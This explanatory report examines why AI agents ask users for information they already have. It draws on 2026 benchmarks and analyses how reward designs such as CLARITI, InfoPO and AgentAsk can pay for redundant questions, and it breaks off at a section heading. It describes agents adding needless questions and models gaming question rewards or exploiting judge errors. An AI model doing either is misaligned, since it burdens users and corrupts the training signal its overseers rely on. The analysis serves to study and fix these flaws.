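# Redundant questions: when AI agents ask for information they already have

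## What makes a question redundant

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as opening files, running programs and placing orders. If its designers allow it, it can also ask its user questions. Some of these questions are redundant because the agent already has the answer or could find it in the material that came with the task. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) includes a task in which an agent must buy gift sets and send them to four addresses, one of them Grant's. The task file says, "Grant's confirmed destination for this purchase is G ADDR2." Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still asked the user, "Which one is Grant's confirmed home address for this delivery?" The agent went on to complete the task correctly, but a person in the user's place would have lost a minute answering a question that the file already settled.

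A minute is not much to lose, but the loss grows with the length of the work. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studies tasks of dozens to hundreds of steps, lists three drawbacks of asking a question: it interrupts the person, it delays the work until the reply comes, and in excess it wears down trust. But an agent that never asks will guess, and a wrong guess can send the parcel to a house that Grant left last year. So whether a question is a mistake depends on what information the agent had when it asked.

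### Terms

An agent works in a loop. At each step, the model reads the record so far, then calls a tool (such as a program that searches a calendar), asks the user a question, or makes its final submission. The software around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The agent's *context* is everything it has received or read so far: the prompt, the files it has opened, the results of its tools and the earlier turns of the conversation.

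When an agent asks the user about a fact f at step t, the question is *redundant* if the context at that step, C(t), and the material supplied with the task, S, together already settle f. It is a *missing-information question* if the task needs f and C(t) and S together leave it open. C(t) and S settle f if a careful reader could use them, without the user's help, to reach a single answer good enough for the task.

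Because C(t) grows, a missing-information question at the fifth step can be redundant at the tenth, after a tool has returned the answer. Some questions are neither. An agent may ask about a detail that it can't determine from the available information but that the task doesn't require, such as Grant's taste in wrapping paper. *Question precision* is the share of an agent's questions that are about information it lacks.

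The task also determines which fact the agent needs. Kimi K3 asked for a home address when the file already gave a "destination for this purchase". That destination may not be where Grant lives, but the agent only needed to know where to send the parcel, so its question was redundant.

Many experiments on redundant questions replace the person with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user and answers from a fixed record. Pu and colleagues delete details from a complete task to make an *underspecified task*, one that lacks information needed for success. Their simulated user sees the complete task, the shortened version that the agent received and a list of the deletions. A simulated user never loses patience, so the burden of a redundant question is recorded only if the experimenter counts it. Experimenters often leave the counting to a *model judge*, a language model that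 labels or scores another model's output, but these judges also make mistakes. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that talk with callers, uses GPT-5.2 to judge whether an agent moved the conversation along without forgetting or repeating things. GPT-5.2's ratings matched the reference labels on 78.7% of 136 development examples.

Two kinds of training can change how often an agent asks questions. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers adjust the parameters of an existing language model so that it becomes more likely to produce the replies in a set of example conversations. If those replies contain many questions, the model will tend to ask many too. *Reinforcement learning* uses the model's own attempts at a task instead of example replies. A program or a model judge gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices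 in high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Where the answer lies

The published account of the Grant case quotes the sentence and the question but does not list the files that Kimi K3 had opened by then. Either the agent had opened the file and failed to use the sentence in its context, or it had failed to open the file. The effect on the user is the same, so the definition covers supplied material as well as context. A developer who wants to fix the problem still has to know which failure occurred, because better use of text already in the context will not help an agent that does not open its files.

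The definition covers only material that came with the task, including any file the user attached. Pu and colleagues go further and have their judge flag questions that the agent could have answered by exploring its surroundings, for instance by listing the contents of a folder. That is reasonable when looking takes almost no effort. It works poorly for an agent with access to a whole company's archive, where a short question may be less trouble for everyone than an hour of searching. A question that a long search would have answered may still be a poor one, but it is not redundant under this definition.

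The answer may also be in an earlier turn. Suppose a caller gives her confirmation number, and the agent uses it to find her booking but later asks her for it. Bogavelli and colleagues instruct their judge to mark this down as "information loss". The agent has asked for the number only once, so this is not a *repeated question*, meaning one it has already asked in the same episode (one run at a task from start to finish). An agent can also repeat a question that is not redundant, because the materials still don't settle it if the user overlooked it the first time or replied that she would have to check.

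Studies do not always separate repeated questions from questions about information already provided. The judge in Pu and colleagues' study uses one flag, "redundant questions", for both, and applies it only when the agent asked more than one question. Kimi K3 requested only one fact in the Grant case, so that flag would not have applied. At most, the case might have received another flag, for "unnecessary" questions about details that the task already states.

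In long episodes, the software may shorten or drop old turns to keep the model's input within its length limit. A dropped turn still counts as context under the definition, because the user supplied the information and should not have to supply it twice. In that case, the software caused the redundant question by discarding the turn, and training the model to read more carefully would not fix the problem.

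### Hard cases

The definition depends heavily on the word "settles", and the materials sometimes contain some kind of answer without clearly settling the question.

**Two sources conflict.** A question is not redundant if two supplied documents disagree and nothing in the context settles which to follow. Wan and colleagues hold that an agent must ask when the evidence cannot establish which statement has authority and the choice leads to incompatible actions. In one of their tasks, a camping purchase depends on whether to count supplies that Sam has conditionally promised. GPT-5.5 decided without asking that they did not count, ordered four pads, and failed the checks on the order, the payment and the inventory. Asking would not have been redundant here, but it would have been if the materials had ranked the statements, for example with a rule that the latest revision of a pledge replaces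 earlier ones. Careful reading would then have given one answer, even if the file were untidy. A user's claim can also conflict with a source. Bogavelli and colleagues expect the agent to ask a clarifying question when a caller claims a four-hour delay, the airline's system shows 45 minutes, and the agent is about to do something irreversible.

**The fact may be out of date.** A recorded fact answers a question only if it holds for the time the task is about. An address in a two-year-old order shows where Grant received parcels two years ago, so a question about his present address is a missing-information question. The sentence available to Kimi K3 was about "this purchase", so it left no such gap. In another case from Wan and colleagues, the file described a credit against a bill as "currently effective", yet GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, asked whether the credit was confirmed or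 still pending. The mere possibility of change can't justify a question, or no written fact would ever settle anything. The agent needs a particular reason for doubt, such as an old date or a later event that bears on the fact. Even then, it should first check any record that would show the current state.

**Some facts can only be inferred from the materials.** Asking for such a fact is redundant if the materials allow only one answer. If they merely make one answer likely, the question asks for missing information. The distinction can be hard to draw, and experimenters can get it wrong. One task in Pu and colleagues' collection supplies April attendance data and salary rates, and asks for a payroll sheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". They deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, and they list the expected question as "What calculation should I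 perform with the attendance and salary data?" That question looks redundant, because the column heading already implies the calculation. A question about overtime would not be redundant if the salary file left open how to pay it. In another of their tasks, the agent must colour the header cells of a spreadsheet, and the deleted words named a particular sky blue. Asking for the colour is not redundant, because the agent can't infer the shade from what remains.

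In the same study, Pu and colleagues test this by running agents several times on each shortened task. They class a deletion as benign if every run reaches the same successful result. That is good evidence that models can fill the gap, but it doesn't prove that the materials determined the answer, because all the runs could have used the same default and it could have happened to be right.

**When the user has asked to review an irreversible step first**, the agent has to ask a *confirmation question*, which states or implies a known fact or a planned action and asks the user to approve it. Even if every fact in the question is already in the file, the user's approval is not, so the question is not redundant. For example, the agent can get that approval by asking, "I am about to send the parcel to G ADDR2; shall I go ahead?" But "Which one is Grant's address?" is redundant even when a review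 is due, because it makes the user supply a fact the agent already has.

Phrasing a question as a request for confirmation doesn't make it any less redundant, unless someone has asked to be consulted or a policy requires confirmation. In Wan and colleagues' third example, the supplied document included an instruction to send an update notification for each rescheduled meeting, but a model called HY4 asked whether it should send them. The question was redundant because the instruction was clear, rescheduling a meeting is easy to undo, and nobody had asked to be consulted.

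Asking a caller to repeat a booking code is not redundant if speech recognition garbled the first answer. If the transcript holds only half the code, the agent doesn't have the information it is asking for. Bogavelli and colleagues exempt such requests when the transcript shows signs of the failure, but agents that ask again without cause still lose marks. They also let an agent read back a code, date, amount or spelled-out name that the caller has just given, even if the transcript looks perfect, because the software may transcribe two different sounds as the same text. This exemption is sensible for voice calls but would make little sense for a code the user had typed, since the agent would have an exact copy.

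### Two meanings of "answerable"

The literature uses the word "answerable" in two opposite ways. In research on reading comprehension, a question is answerable when the passage given to the model contains the answer. Some studies of agents keep this sense, and their "answerability check" tests whether the agent could have answered its own question from its context. The agent should not have asked a question that passes this check.

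*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studies agents that receive incomplete reports of software faults. It uses "answerable" for questions that the agent should ask, where the information is absent from the incomplete report but present in the full one, and it labels redundant questions separately. "Answerable" is meant to reflect what a user can be expected to know. Somebody who reports a fault can usually copy out an error message but is unlikely to know the internal state of the cache manager. The full report only approximates the user's knowledge, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues concede, since a real user may know more or less than she wrote down.

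A rise in the share of "answerable" questions is an improvement in the sense used by Vijayvargiya and colleagues but a decline in the sense used in reading comprehension, so a reader who confuses the two will misinterpret the results. From here on, this report replaces the word with two terms. A *context check* tests whether an agent could have answered a question from its context. A question is *user-answerable* if the user could answer it, whether or not the context already does. "User-answerable" is broader than the label in *Asking What Matters* because it includes redundant questions. Kimi K3's question about Grant was both user-answerable and redundant.

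## Why a reward for asking can pay for redundant questions

A training reward that checked only whether the user could answer would have scored Kimi K3's question about Grant as a success. Developers have reason to reward questions, though. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) started with a model that, after supervised fine-tuning, never asked for clarification, even when a query had two possible meanings. Whether a reward also encourages redundant questions depends on what it measures: that the agent asked, that the user could answer, that the reply reduced uncertainty, or that the task succeeded.

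A small reward can be enough to make redundant questions a habit. Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight receives an extra 0.05 for a redundant question and the attempts are otherwise equal, the division puts that attempt as far above the others as a whole extra point would. Tied outcome scores are common early in training. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated customer-service tasks, and at first all the attempts in 76.3% of groups had the same outcome score.

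### A fixed bonus for asking

The simplest reward adds a bonus b when the agent asks a question and perhaps subtracts a penalty c for the extra turn. Every question then changes the reward by b − c, whatever its content, so asking for Grant's address increases the reward whenever b is larger than c.

Half of the reward in *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a reward for asking alone. The model earns one point for format if its output contains a block of reasoning and a question to the user, correctly marked and in the right order, whatever the question asks. The other half is a quality score from a model judge, and one criterion is whether the question moves the task forward instead of restating information. A redundant question should score lower on quality, but it still earns the point for format.

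Li and colleagues base their bonus on a label attached to the query. If the query is ambiguous, an attempt gains 0.30 for asking at least once and loses 0.30 for not asking. If the query is clear, it loses 0.30 for asking and gains nothing for not asking. The label partly substitutes for checking the context, because a clear query leaves nothing that the agent needs to ask. On an ambiguous query, however, any question earns the bonus. Suppose a query about a company's accounts doesn't specify the year, but the table supplied with it gives the currency. An agent that asks about the currency scores 0.60 more on this part of the reward than one that asks nothing. For one dataset, the recipe also subtracts a penalty for each turn, but only 0.03.

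The bonus can favour asking about every query, whether or not it is ambiguous. If a share p of the queries is ambiguous, an agent that always asks earns 0.30 × (2p − 1) on average, and an agent that never asks earns −0.30 × p. Always asking does better once p passes one third. In the study's three datasets, the ambiguous share is 16%, 22% and 79%, so always asking beats never asking only in the third.

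Li and colleagues combine the bonus with a credit for information gain. They also ran experiments without that credit, so nothing scored the content of a question. A model with 3 billion parameters went on asking about as often, but the accuracy of its answers after a question fell to nearly zero. In a 7-billion-parameter model the drop was modest, from 0.768 to 0.700 on a scale that measures word overlap with the correct answer. So a bonus can keep a model asking questions even when they have lost most of their usefulness, at least in a small model and a single training run. The study does not separate redundant questions from vague ones, which would lower accuracy in the same way.

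### Credit for questions the user can answer

Rewarding user-answerable questions discourages an agent from asking people about the internal state of a cache manager, but it also encourages redundant questions more reliably than any of the other designs. The simulated user usually answers from the full record that the experimenter cut down to make the agent's prompt, so anything still in the prompt is also in the record. A question about a stated fact is therefore certain to be user-answerable, but a question about a real gap may not be, because the missing information may never have been written down. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give the example of a model that asks which exit code a build returns when the fault report already says the build fails with exit code 1.

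Suppose the reward is the share of an agent's questions that the user can answer, and that users can answer 40% of questions about missing information. (Vijayvargiya and colleagues' figure for GPT-5's questions is 37%.) An agent that asks four questions about missing information then scores 0.4 on average, and one that asks four redundant questions scores 1.0. Each time the agent replaces one of the four missing-information questions with a redundant one, its expected score rises by 0.15.

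The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty, w times the share of questions that are redundant. The size of w matters:

| Questions asked | No penalty | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four missing-information | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two of each | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Four redundant | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With w at 0.5, the redundant questions still score higher. Four of them earn 1 − w, so w has to exceed 0.6 before the missing-information questions score higher. That threshold rises as users become able to answer fewer of the missing-information questions. If they could answer only 20%, w would have to exceed 0.8. Mistakes by the judge weaken the penalty further. Even with w at 1, the redundant questions score higher if the judge catches fewer than 60% of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues avoid some of this problem by filtering out sets of mostly redundant questions before they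 score anything else.

The same weakness appears in a published reward without such a filter in its main formula. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has a simulated user grade each question by the effort of answering it. A question is "low-effort" if its answer follows from the original, precise prompt. The agent sees only a vaguer version of that prompt. An attempt gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. It loses 0.1 for each question that the user thinks about but can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to read documentation or inspect code. A question about a detail still stated in the vague prompt is therefore always low-effort. The bonus is small, but the penalties also favor redundant questions, because only questions about missing information risk them.

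Sun and colleagues' evaluation score has a related loophole. If the agent gives a wrong solution to a vague prompt without asking anything, the session counts as high-effort and scores 0 for interaction quality. Under the stated rules, the same wrong solution would score 1 if the agent had first asked about one detail it already had.

Even a reward that credits only questions about missing information can favor redundant ones. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives each incomplete query a checklist of points for the agent to clarify. A question that targets at least one point earns 0.8, and one that targets none loses 0.8, which should include redundant questions. But answering too early loses 2.0, so an agent that can't find the gap scores 1.2 higher at that turn by asking about something it already knows than by answering. It can also add redundant requests to a good question and still earn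 the full 0.8.

### Credit for reduced uncertainty

A reward can instead measure how much the agent learned from the reply. For a fact f that the task needs, the gain from a question at step t is

gain = log P(f | C(t), reply) − log P(f | C(t)),

where P is the probability that some reader gives to the true value of f. If the context C(t) settles f, an ideal reader already gives that value a probability of 1. Both logarithms are then zero, so the question earns nothing, and any charge for the turn makes it a loss.

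This result applies only to information in the context. If the answer is in a supplied file that the agent has not opened, even an ideal reader of C(t) is uncertain, and the reply removes that uncertainty, so the question earns full credit even though it is redundant. If Kimi K3 had not yet opened the file with Grant's address, its question would have earned this reward.

Kong and colleagues prove a version of the ideal case. On average, their reward equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the agent's next action, given the history. This is zero when the history already determines the reply. They also prove that an agent facing M equally likely intentions can't succeed reliably without collecting about log M nats of information (nats are the unit for natural logarithms). For four possible addresses, that is 1.39 nats. But this second proof assumes that the user's intention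 is independent of the starting context. If the prompt already determines the intention, the agent needs no information from the user.

Real training has no ideal reader, so a language model has to supply the probabilities. Kong and colleagues use the model they are training and compare the probability of its next action after the real reply with the probability of the same action after the placeholder "No information found." Li and colleagues use a frozen copy of their starting model and compare the probability of the correct final answer with and without the reply.

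Suppose that the scoring model has overlooked the sentence about Grant. It gives the correct address a probability of 0.2 before the user replies and 0.9 afterwards, a gain of about 1.5 nats. Li and colleagues multiply the gain by 0.3, so the redundant question would receive a reward of 0.45. If the scoring model had used the sentence, the probability might rise only from 0.90 to 0.95, and the question would get less than 0.02. A missing-information question that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 would also get 0.45, because the formula doesn't take into account why the probability was low. The probabilities here are invented, and the argument is an inference from the formula.

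Kong and colleagues ran two checks that are relevant to redundant questions, though neither tests them directly. The first sorted their agents' actions on the customer-service tasks and found that "good" actions earned an average of 0.380 from the information reward, against 0.017 for "meaningless" ones. The meaningless class includes repeated requests for clarification, which is encouraging, but it also includes empty messages and invalid tool calls. A redundant question that the agent asked for the first time would count as good, since their rule accepts any non-empty message that doesn't repeat earlier content. The second check compared targeted questions, such as a request for an order number, with generic ones, such as "Could you tell me more?" Targeted questions made up 58.8% of the turns with the highest information reward, and generic ones 12.4%. But a request for an order number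 that the customer had already given would also count as targeted.

A frozen scoring model keeps missing the same facts, so it could keep rewarding a redundant question after the agent in training had learned to find the fact for itself. If the agent's own probabilities set the reward, the reward for that question would shrink as the agent's reading improved. Li and colleagues tried this and got much worse results overall, with the agent asking about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3% under the frozen model. Their comparison doesn't show what happened to redundant questions.

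A reward can also count information without using a model's probabilities. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) gives a question credit for the units of information it brings out, up to a cap, and gives no credit to a question that makes no progress. This avoids the problem of the inattentive reader if the count leaves out everything the prompt already states.

### Credit for task success alone

Suppose the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure. An agent that reads its file correctly will send Grant's parcel to the right house whether or not it asks first. The redundant question does not change the reward, so training does not discourage it.

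An agent that sometimes overlooks an address in its file can increase its expected reward by asking for it. If it uses the address in the file 80% of the time and an address in a fresh reply 95% of the time, asking raises its expected reward by 0.15, and only a penalty above 0.15 per turn would discourage the question. That penalty would also discourage a question about missing information that raised the chance of success by 0.10. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) reports this trade-off in training, where penalising the number of interactions reduced the user's effort but could also harm performance on the task.

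Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply a penalty for asking when the agent decides whether to ask, rather than during training. Their agent estimates how well it would do after hearing the answer, subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and writing the reply, and asks only if the result is better than what it expects from acting immediately. They object to using information gain alone because it doesn't account for this effort and can favour questions irrelevant to the task. Under their rule, an agent that took in everything it had been told would never ask a redundant question, since the answer could not improve its action. But their agent relies on a language model to propose what the user might want. If that model overlooks a stated fact, it may propose possibilities that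 the fact rules out, and a redundant question will then seem worth asking.

Models don't necessarily ask many questions when asking carries no penalty. When Li and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on answer quality alone, it asked about 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones. The model never asked before training, and this reward did little to encourage it. Sun and colleagues started from a model that did ask. Training on task success alone raised its score for locating the faulty code from 38.59 to 56.77, while the share of sessions with low user effort barely changed, from 43.70% to 42.45%. This is consistent with a success-only reward leaving questioning habits mostly unchanged, although the effort measure doesn't distinguish redundant questions from useful ones.

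### From incentive to habit

All this shows that such rewards permit redundant questions, but not that a reward caused them in any released model. Developers mostly don't publish the rewards they train with, and Kimi K3's question about Grant would look the same whether or not its training had rewarded questions. Redundant questions can also have other causes. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' model often asked about stated details after supervised fine-tuning, before they had given it any reward for asking.

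But a reward can strengthen a habit it didn't create. If a model still asks a few redundant questions after fine-tuning, a poorly designed reward can reinforce them. A developer can check for this flaw before training by calculating what an attempt full of redundant questions would earn. How much training reinforces redundant questions will also depend on the rest of the reward. In Sun and colleagues' design, for instance, an agent that collects 0.05 for safe questions but never asks the one that would have solved the task gives up far more than it gains.

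## Training experiments that produced and removed the habit

Vijayvargiya and colleagues fine-tuned a model, which left it with the habit of asking for details it had already been given, and then trained it with a reward designed to stop this. Their study does not include the comparison needed to show whether rewarding questions that users can answer makes the habit worse.

### Training CLARITI

The model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters and only writes questions. It takes a bug report and produces all its questions at once. GPT-5, as the simulated user, answers them from the complete report, and a separate coding agent then tries to fix the bug. The context check is simple because the bug report is CLARITI's only input. But the check ignores the project's files, which also come with the task. If a question could be answered from those files, such as one about a setting's default value,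 the information is still labeled as missing, so the labels may overlook some redundant questions.

The test reports describe 500 real faults from SWE-bench Verified, which includes tests to check each repair. GPT-5 marked which of six kinds of information each report contained: error details, steps to reproduce the fault, expected behaviour, advice on the repair, software versions and outside references. It then rewrote the report without some of them. On a sample of 700 shortened reports, a coding agent that could not ask questions repaired 23.7% of the faults, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete reports.

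During testing, GPT-5 also acts as the judge and compares each question with both versions of the report. It labels each question "answerable", "redundant" or "unanswerable". The last label covers questions that neither version answers and questions as vague as "Can you provide more details?"

Some questions are hard to classify as redundant or not, because the rewriting instructions let GPT-5 keep a vague description of the error where the report would read unnaturally without one. If the description is just that the output looks wrong, a question about the output is redundant only if that is enough information to make the repair.

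The training reports came from different projects, and a different model, DeepSeek-V3, prepared them. It removed information from each report, listed what was missing and turned each gap into a question. This produced 3,000 pairs of reports and questions for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3 8B, an open model. The researchers kept another 1,000 reports for reinforcement learning.

After fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B often asked about details already in the report, and it reused generic questions whatever the fault was. This is surprising because its training examples were supposed to contain only questions about missing information. Perhaps the model learned what a good question looks like without learning to check the report before asking. Another possible cause is that the researchers removed any example question that named something found only in the full report. The remaining questions used names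 from the shortened report, and a model could imitate them badly by asking about details already stated there. The study tests neither explanation. It also gives no figures for the model before fine-tuning, so the model may already have had the habit.

### Four rewards, with redundancy first

In reinforcement learning, a larger model, Qwen3 32B, judged each set of questions in four stages.

| Stage | Score | If the score is low |
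|---|---|---|
| 1. Non-redundancy | 1 − (redundant questions ÷ all questions) | Below 0.5, the judge rejects the set |
| 2. Diversity | 1 − (similar questions ÷ all questions) | Below 0.5, the judge rejects the set |
| 3. Answerability | questions that the full report answers ÷ all questions | The reward falls |
| 4. Task relevance | average weight of the questions' categories | The reward falls |

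A set that passes the first two stages earns the average of the four scores:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance).

The first stage is a context check in two steps. The judge tries to answer each question from the shortened report alone and writes "I don't know" where it can't. It then reviews the questions it could answer and decides which are redundant. The second step helps avoid marking a question redundant when the report only half explains the answer, but it might also let through a question that asks for both a stated detail and a new one.

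The diversity stage checks for questions that resemble others in the same set or in recent sets written for other reports. Asking for the software version is not redundant if the report omits it, but a model that asks every time may be ignoring the report.

For the relevance stage, the researchers estimated how strongly each kind of information was associated with a successful repair. The study gives two lists of weights. In the list that roughly reproduces the study's reported scores, error details have a weight of 1.0 and outside references 0.23. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap.

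The redundancy stage has to come first because the answerability stage would otherwise give full scores to questions about stated details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use the question about a stated exit code as an example of what the model asks without it. Under the scoring formulas, a set of distinct questions about stated error details would score 1.0 for diversity, answerability and relevance. In the final evaluation, CLARITI's questions scored 0.373 for answerability and 0.622 for relevance, so even with a perfect diversity score they would average about 0.67 across those three stages.

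The first stage removes most of this advantage, but a set of four questions with two redundant ones still passes, because a score of exactly 0.5 is enough. The next table shows the reward for four distinct questions with an average relevance of 0.6, assuming users can answer 40% of the missing-information questions.

| Redundant questions out of four | Non-redundancy | Answerability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
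| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.25 | not scored | 0 or 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.00 | not scored | 0 |

(The fourth row has two values because the study's main text gives a rejected set no reward at all, while its appendix withholds only the scores for later stages.)

Cutting the redundant questions in a set from three to two raises the reward by at least 0.64, but removing the last two adds only 0.05. The reward therefore strongly discourages sets that are mostly redundant but only weakly discourages redundant questions in a set that passes. In a passing set, a redundant question scores the same as an unanswerable one from the same category, because it loses a point for non-redundancy but gains one for answerability. It scores higher if the stated detail belongs to a category with a higher weight. A model that can't produce another answerable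 question therefore loses no reward by asking for a detail it already has, as long as half the set is sound.

### What changed during training

Most sets of questions failed the first stage early in reinforcement learning, which is the best evidence of how common the habit was. The fine-tuned model averaged 1.5 questions per report in the later tests, and a set of one or two questions fails only if every question in it is redundant. If the sets were as short in training, the judge probably considered more than half the model's questions redundant at the start.

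Non-redundancy improved first, then diversity, while answerability and relevance rose more gradually. The researchers suggest that the model learned to avoid redundancy early because it can check its questions against the report, whereas it has to guess what a user might know beyond the report. This is plausible, but the design could also explain the order. A set of questions earns nothing for answerability until it passes the first two stages, so the model had little chance to improve at later stages while most of its sets were failing the earlier ones.

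The average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 over 200 training steps. A set with no redundant or similar questions, and with CLARITI's evaluation scores in the other two stages, would receive a reward of 0.75. The final reward may have been lower because some questions were still redundant, or because scores in the other stages were lower than in the evaluation.

In the final test, the coding agent worked on 250 shortened reports, with questions drawn from different sources. The last column gives the study's answerability score.

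| Source of questions | Faults repaired | Questions per report | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned model | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.382 |
| CLARITI trained without stage 3 | 24.4% | 2.5 | 0.341 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 0.339 |
| CLARITI trained without stage 4 | 32.0% | 2.2 | 0.390 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 |
| None, but with the full report | 41.6% | – | – |

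CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Their repairs differed by three faults out of 250, too few to show that either model asks better questions, but a user would notice being asked two fewer questions per report. CLARITI directed 26.4% of its questions at error details, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5, and the researchers credit this focus for much of its efficiency. They do not report how many of either model's questions were redundant, so the source of the reduction remains unclear.

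The success rates can't substitute for that number either. Reinforcement learning raised the repair rate by 12.6 percentage points over the fine-tuned model, but it also doubled the number of questions, and any of the four rewards could have contributed. A redundant question may also do no harm to the repair.

The answerability scores are equally hard to use. The "answerable" label excludes redundant questions. If the score is the share of all questions given that label, redundant and unanswerable questions together made up about 62% of the total after fine-tuning and 63% after reinforcement learning, so any fall in the redundant share would have come with a similar rise in the unanswerable share. But the researchers dropped redundant questions from an earlier analysis in the same study. If they did so here too, the score doesn't measure redundancy.

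One case in the study concerns a fault in the plotting library Matplotlib. GPT-5 Nano asked whether the fault also appeared with numbers or dates on the horizontal axis, whether the user had tried other combinations of plots, and whether the fault depended on the component that draws the image. The main text calls all three questions redundant, but the appendix labels the last one unanswerable. GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, and CLARITI asked none.

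When CLARITI asked nothing, the user was spared some useless questions, but the gap in the report remained. Vijayvargiya and colleagues don't report whether the coding agent managed without the missing information. They think the silence was probably a by-product of penalties for poor questions, not a policy that the model learned explicitly. The formulas neither confirm nor rule this out, because each score requires dividing by the number of questions and is undefined when there are none. The researchers don't explain what reward the model received for asking no questions.

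The study prints every model's questions for three faults. CLARITI asked five questions across those three, and none was redundant. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often CLARITI asks redundant questions overall, a rate the study doesn't report.

### The missing comparison

The study provides fairly good evidence that rewarding the model for asking questions the user could answer did not create the habit, since the model already had it when reinforcement learning began.

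The researchers argue that the reward would have strengthened the habit and give an example, but they report no measurement of this effect. They trained one version of CLARITI without the answerability stage and another without the relevance stage, but neither the main results nor the appendix includes a version without the redundancy stage. They describe the exit-code failure without reporting how often it happened or any training run that produced it. They may have seen it in an unreported trial or worked out from the formulas that it would happen.

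A direct test would start several training runs from the same fine-tuned model. Some would use the answerability and relevance rewards without the redundancy stage, and others would use all the stages. If these rewards strengthen the habit, the first group should ask a larger share of redundant questions than the starting model did. A third group, trained without the redundancy and answerability stages, would show whether the answerability reward was responsible. A judge not used in training would have to count the redundant questions, because a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of the judge used to train it.

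The version without the answerability stage can't serve as a substitute, because it kept the redundancy stage and the study doesn't give its redundancy rate. Its poor result is also hard to interpret. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take the fall to 24.4% as proof that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by cluttering its context. But GPT-5 Nano had almost the same answerability score, asked twice as many questions and still helped the agent repair 29.6% of the faults. Something other than the answerability score must explain part of the difference. It could be redundancy, or it could be chance, since the table gives one result per version and no spread across repeated training runs.

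The evidence that the redundancy stage reduced the habit is better, though still incomplete. Most sets failed the check at the beginning, the model was rewarded for passing it, and its non-redundancy score rose before the others, so the reward probably contributed. But the judge that awarded the points also measured the improvement, and the study does not give the share of redundant questions before and after training as judged by GPT-5.

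### Unneeded questions in InfoPO and AgentAsk

Kong and colleagues did train their model with and without a safeguard against unneeded questions, although their concern was generic questions, not redundant ones. They worried that a model could exploit InfoPO's information reward by asking broad questions that bring long replies, and they reduce the risk with a gate that multiplies this reward by

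g = 1 / (1 + e^(σ/T)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome scores in a group of attempts and T is a constant. If all the attempts score the same, g is 0.5, and the model can still learn from the information reward. Once the outcomes differ, the gate shrinks that reward. On the customer-service tasks, T is 0.05. If one attempt in five succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, σ is 0.4 and g drops to about 0.0003.

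Training without the gate raised the share of generic questions among the tenth of turns with the highest information reward from 12.4% to 31.2%, and lowered the share of targeted ones from 58.8% to 32.3%. Generic questions earned slightly more on average than targeted ones, 0.27 against 0.24. Episodes grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5. Because the two versions differed only in the gate, this is better evidence than anything in the CLARITI study that a reward can encourage unneeded questions, although the labels do not identify which questions were redundant.

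InfoPO also suggests that such habits may begin before reinforcement learning. Kong and colleagues did no fine-tuning before that stage, yet they describe their starting model's customer-service conversations as "excessively redundant", by which they mean wasted turns in general, including bad tool calls. The conversations became shorter from the start of training, so in this case a reward for information reduced the waste.

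AgentAsk, a small model trained by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), limits how often it asks but doesn't check whether a question was necessary. It monitors messages between AI agents and can question one of the two agents about a message, so its questions don't directly burden a human user. For each message, it earns 1 point if it asks and the message then needs no further clarification, loses 1 point if another question is necessary, and earns 0 if it stays silent. A question about a complete message meets the condition for the full point because nothing needed clarifying, even though silence would have been the better choice.

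Two other parts of the training work against such questions. The fine-tuning examples include messages for which the correct response is to ask nothing, and the reward subtracts

λ × max(c − 1, 0),

where c counts recent questions and λ sets the size of the penalty. The first question in each stretch of messages is therefore free. After that, a necessary question costs as much as an unneeded one. The final score for the task does little to separate them.

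Lin and colleagues removed the frequency penalty in tests with three multi-agent systems on five benchmarks. The extra running cost rose in 11 of the 15 combinations and fell in the other four, which suggests that the penalty usually restrained the model. They don't report how many of the additional questions were unnecessary. They report that 82.5% of AgentAsk's interventions for missing data needed no follow-up, but this measure uses the same condition as the reward, so it would also count a question about data that was never missing as a success.

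## Studies that label each question against the context

The CLARITI study doesn't report a redundancy rate. Measuring one requires checking whether the agent already had the answer to each question it asked. Several studies from 2026 label agents' questions in roughly this way, but all of them take shortcuts, and none of their percentages is a plain redundancy rate.

### Labelling a question

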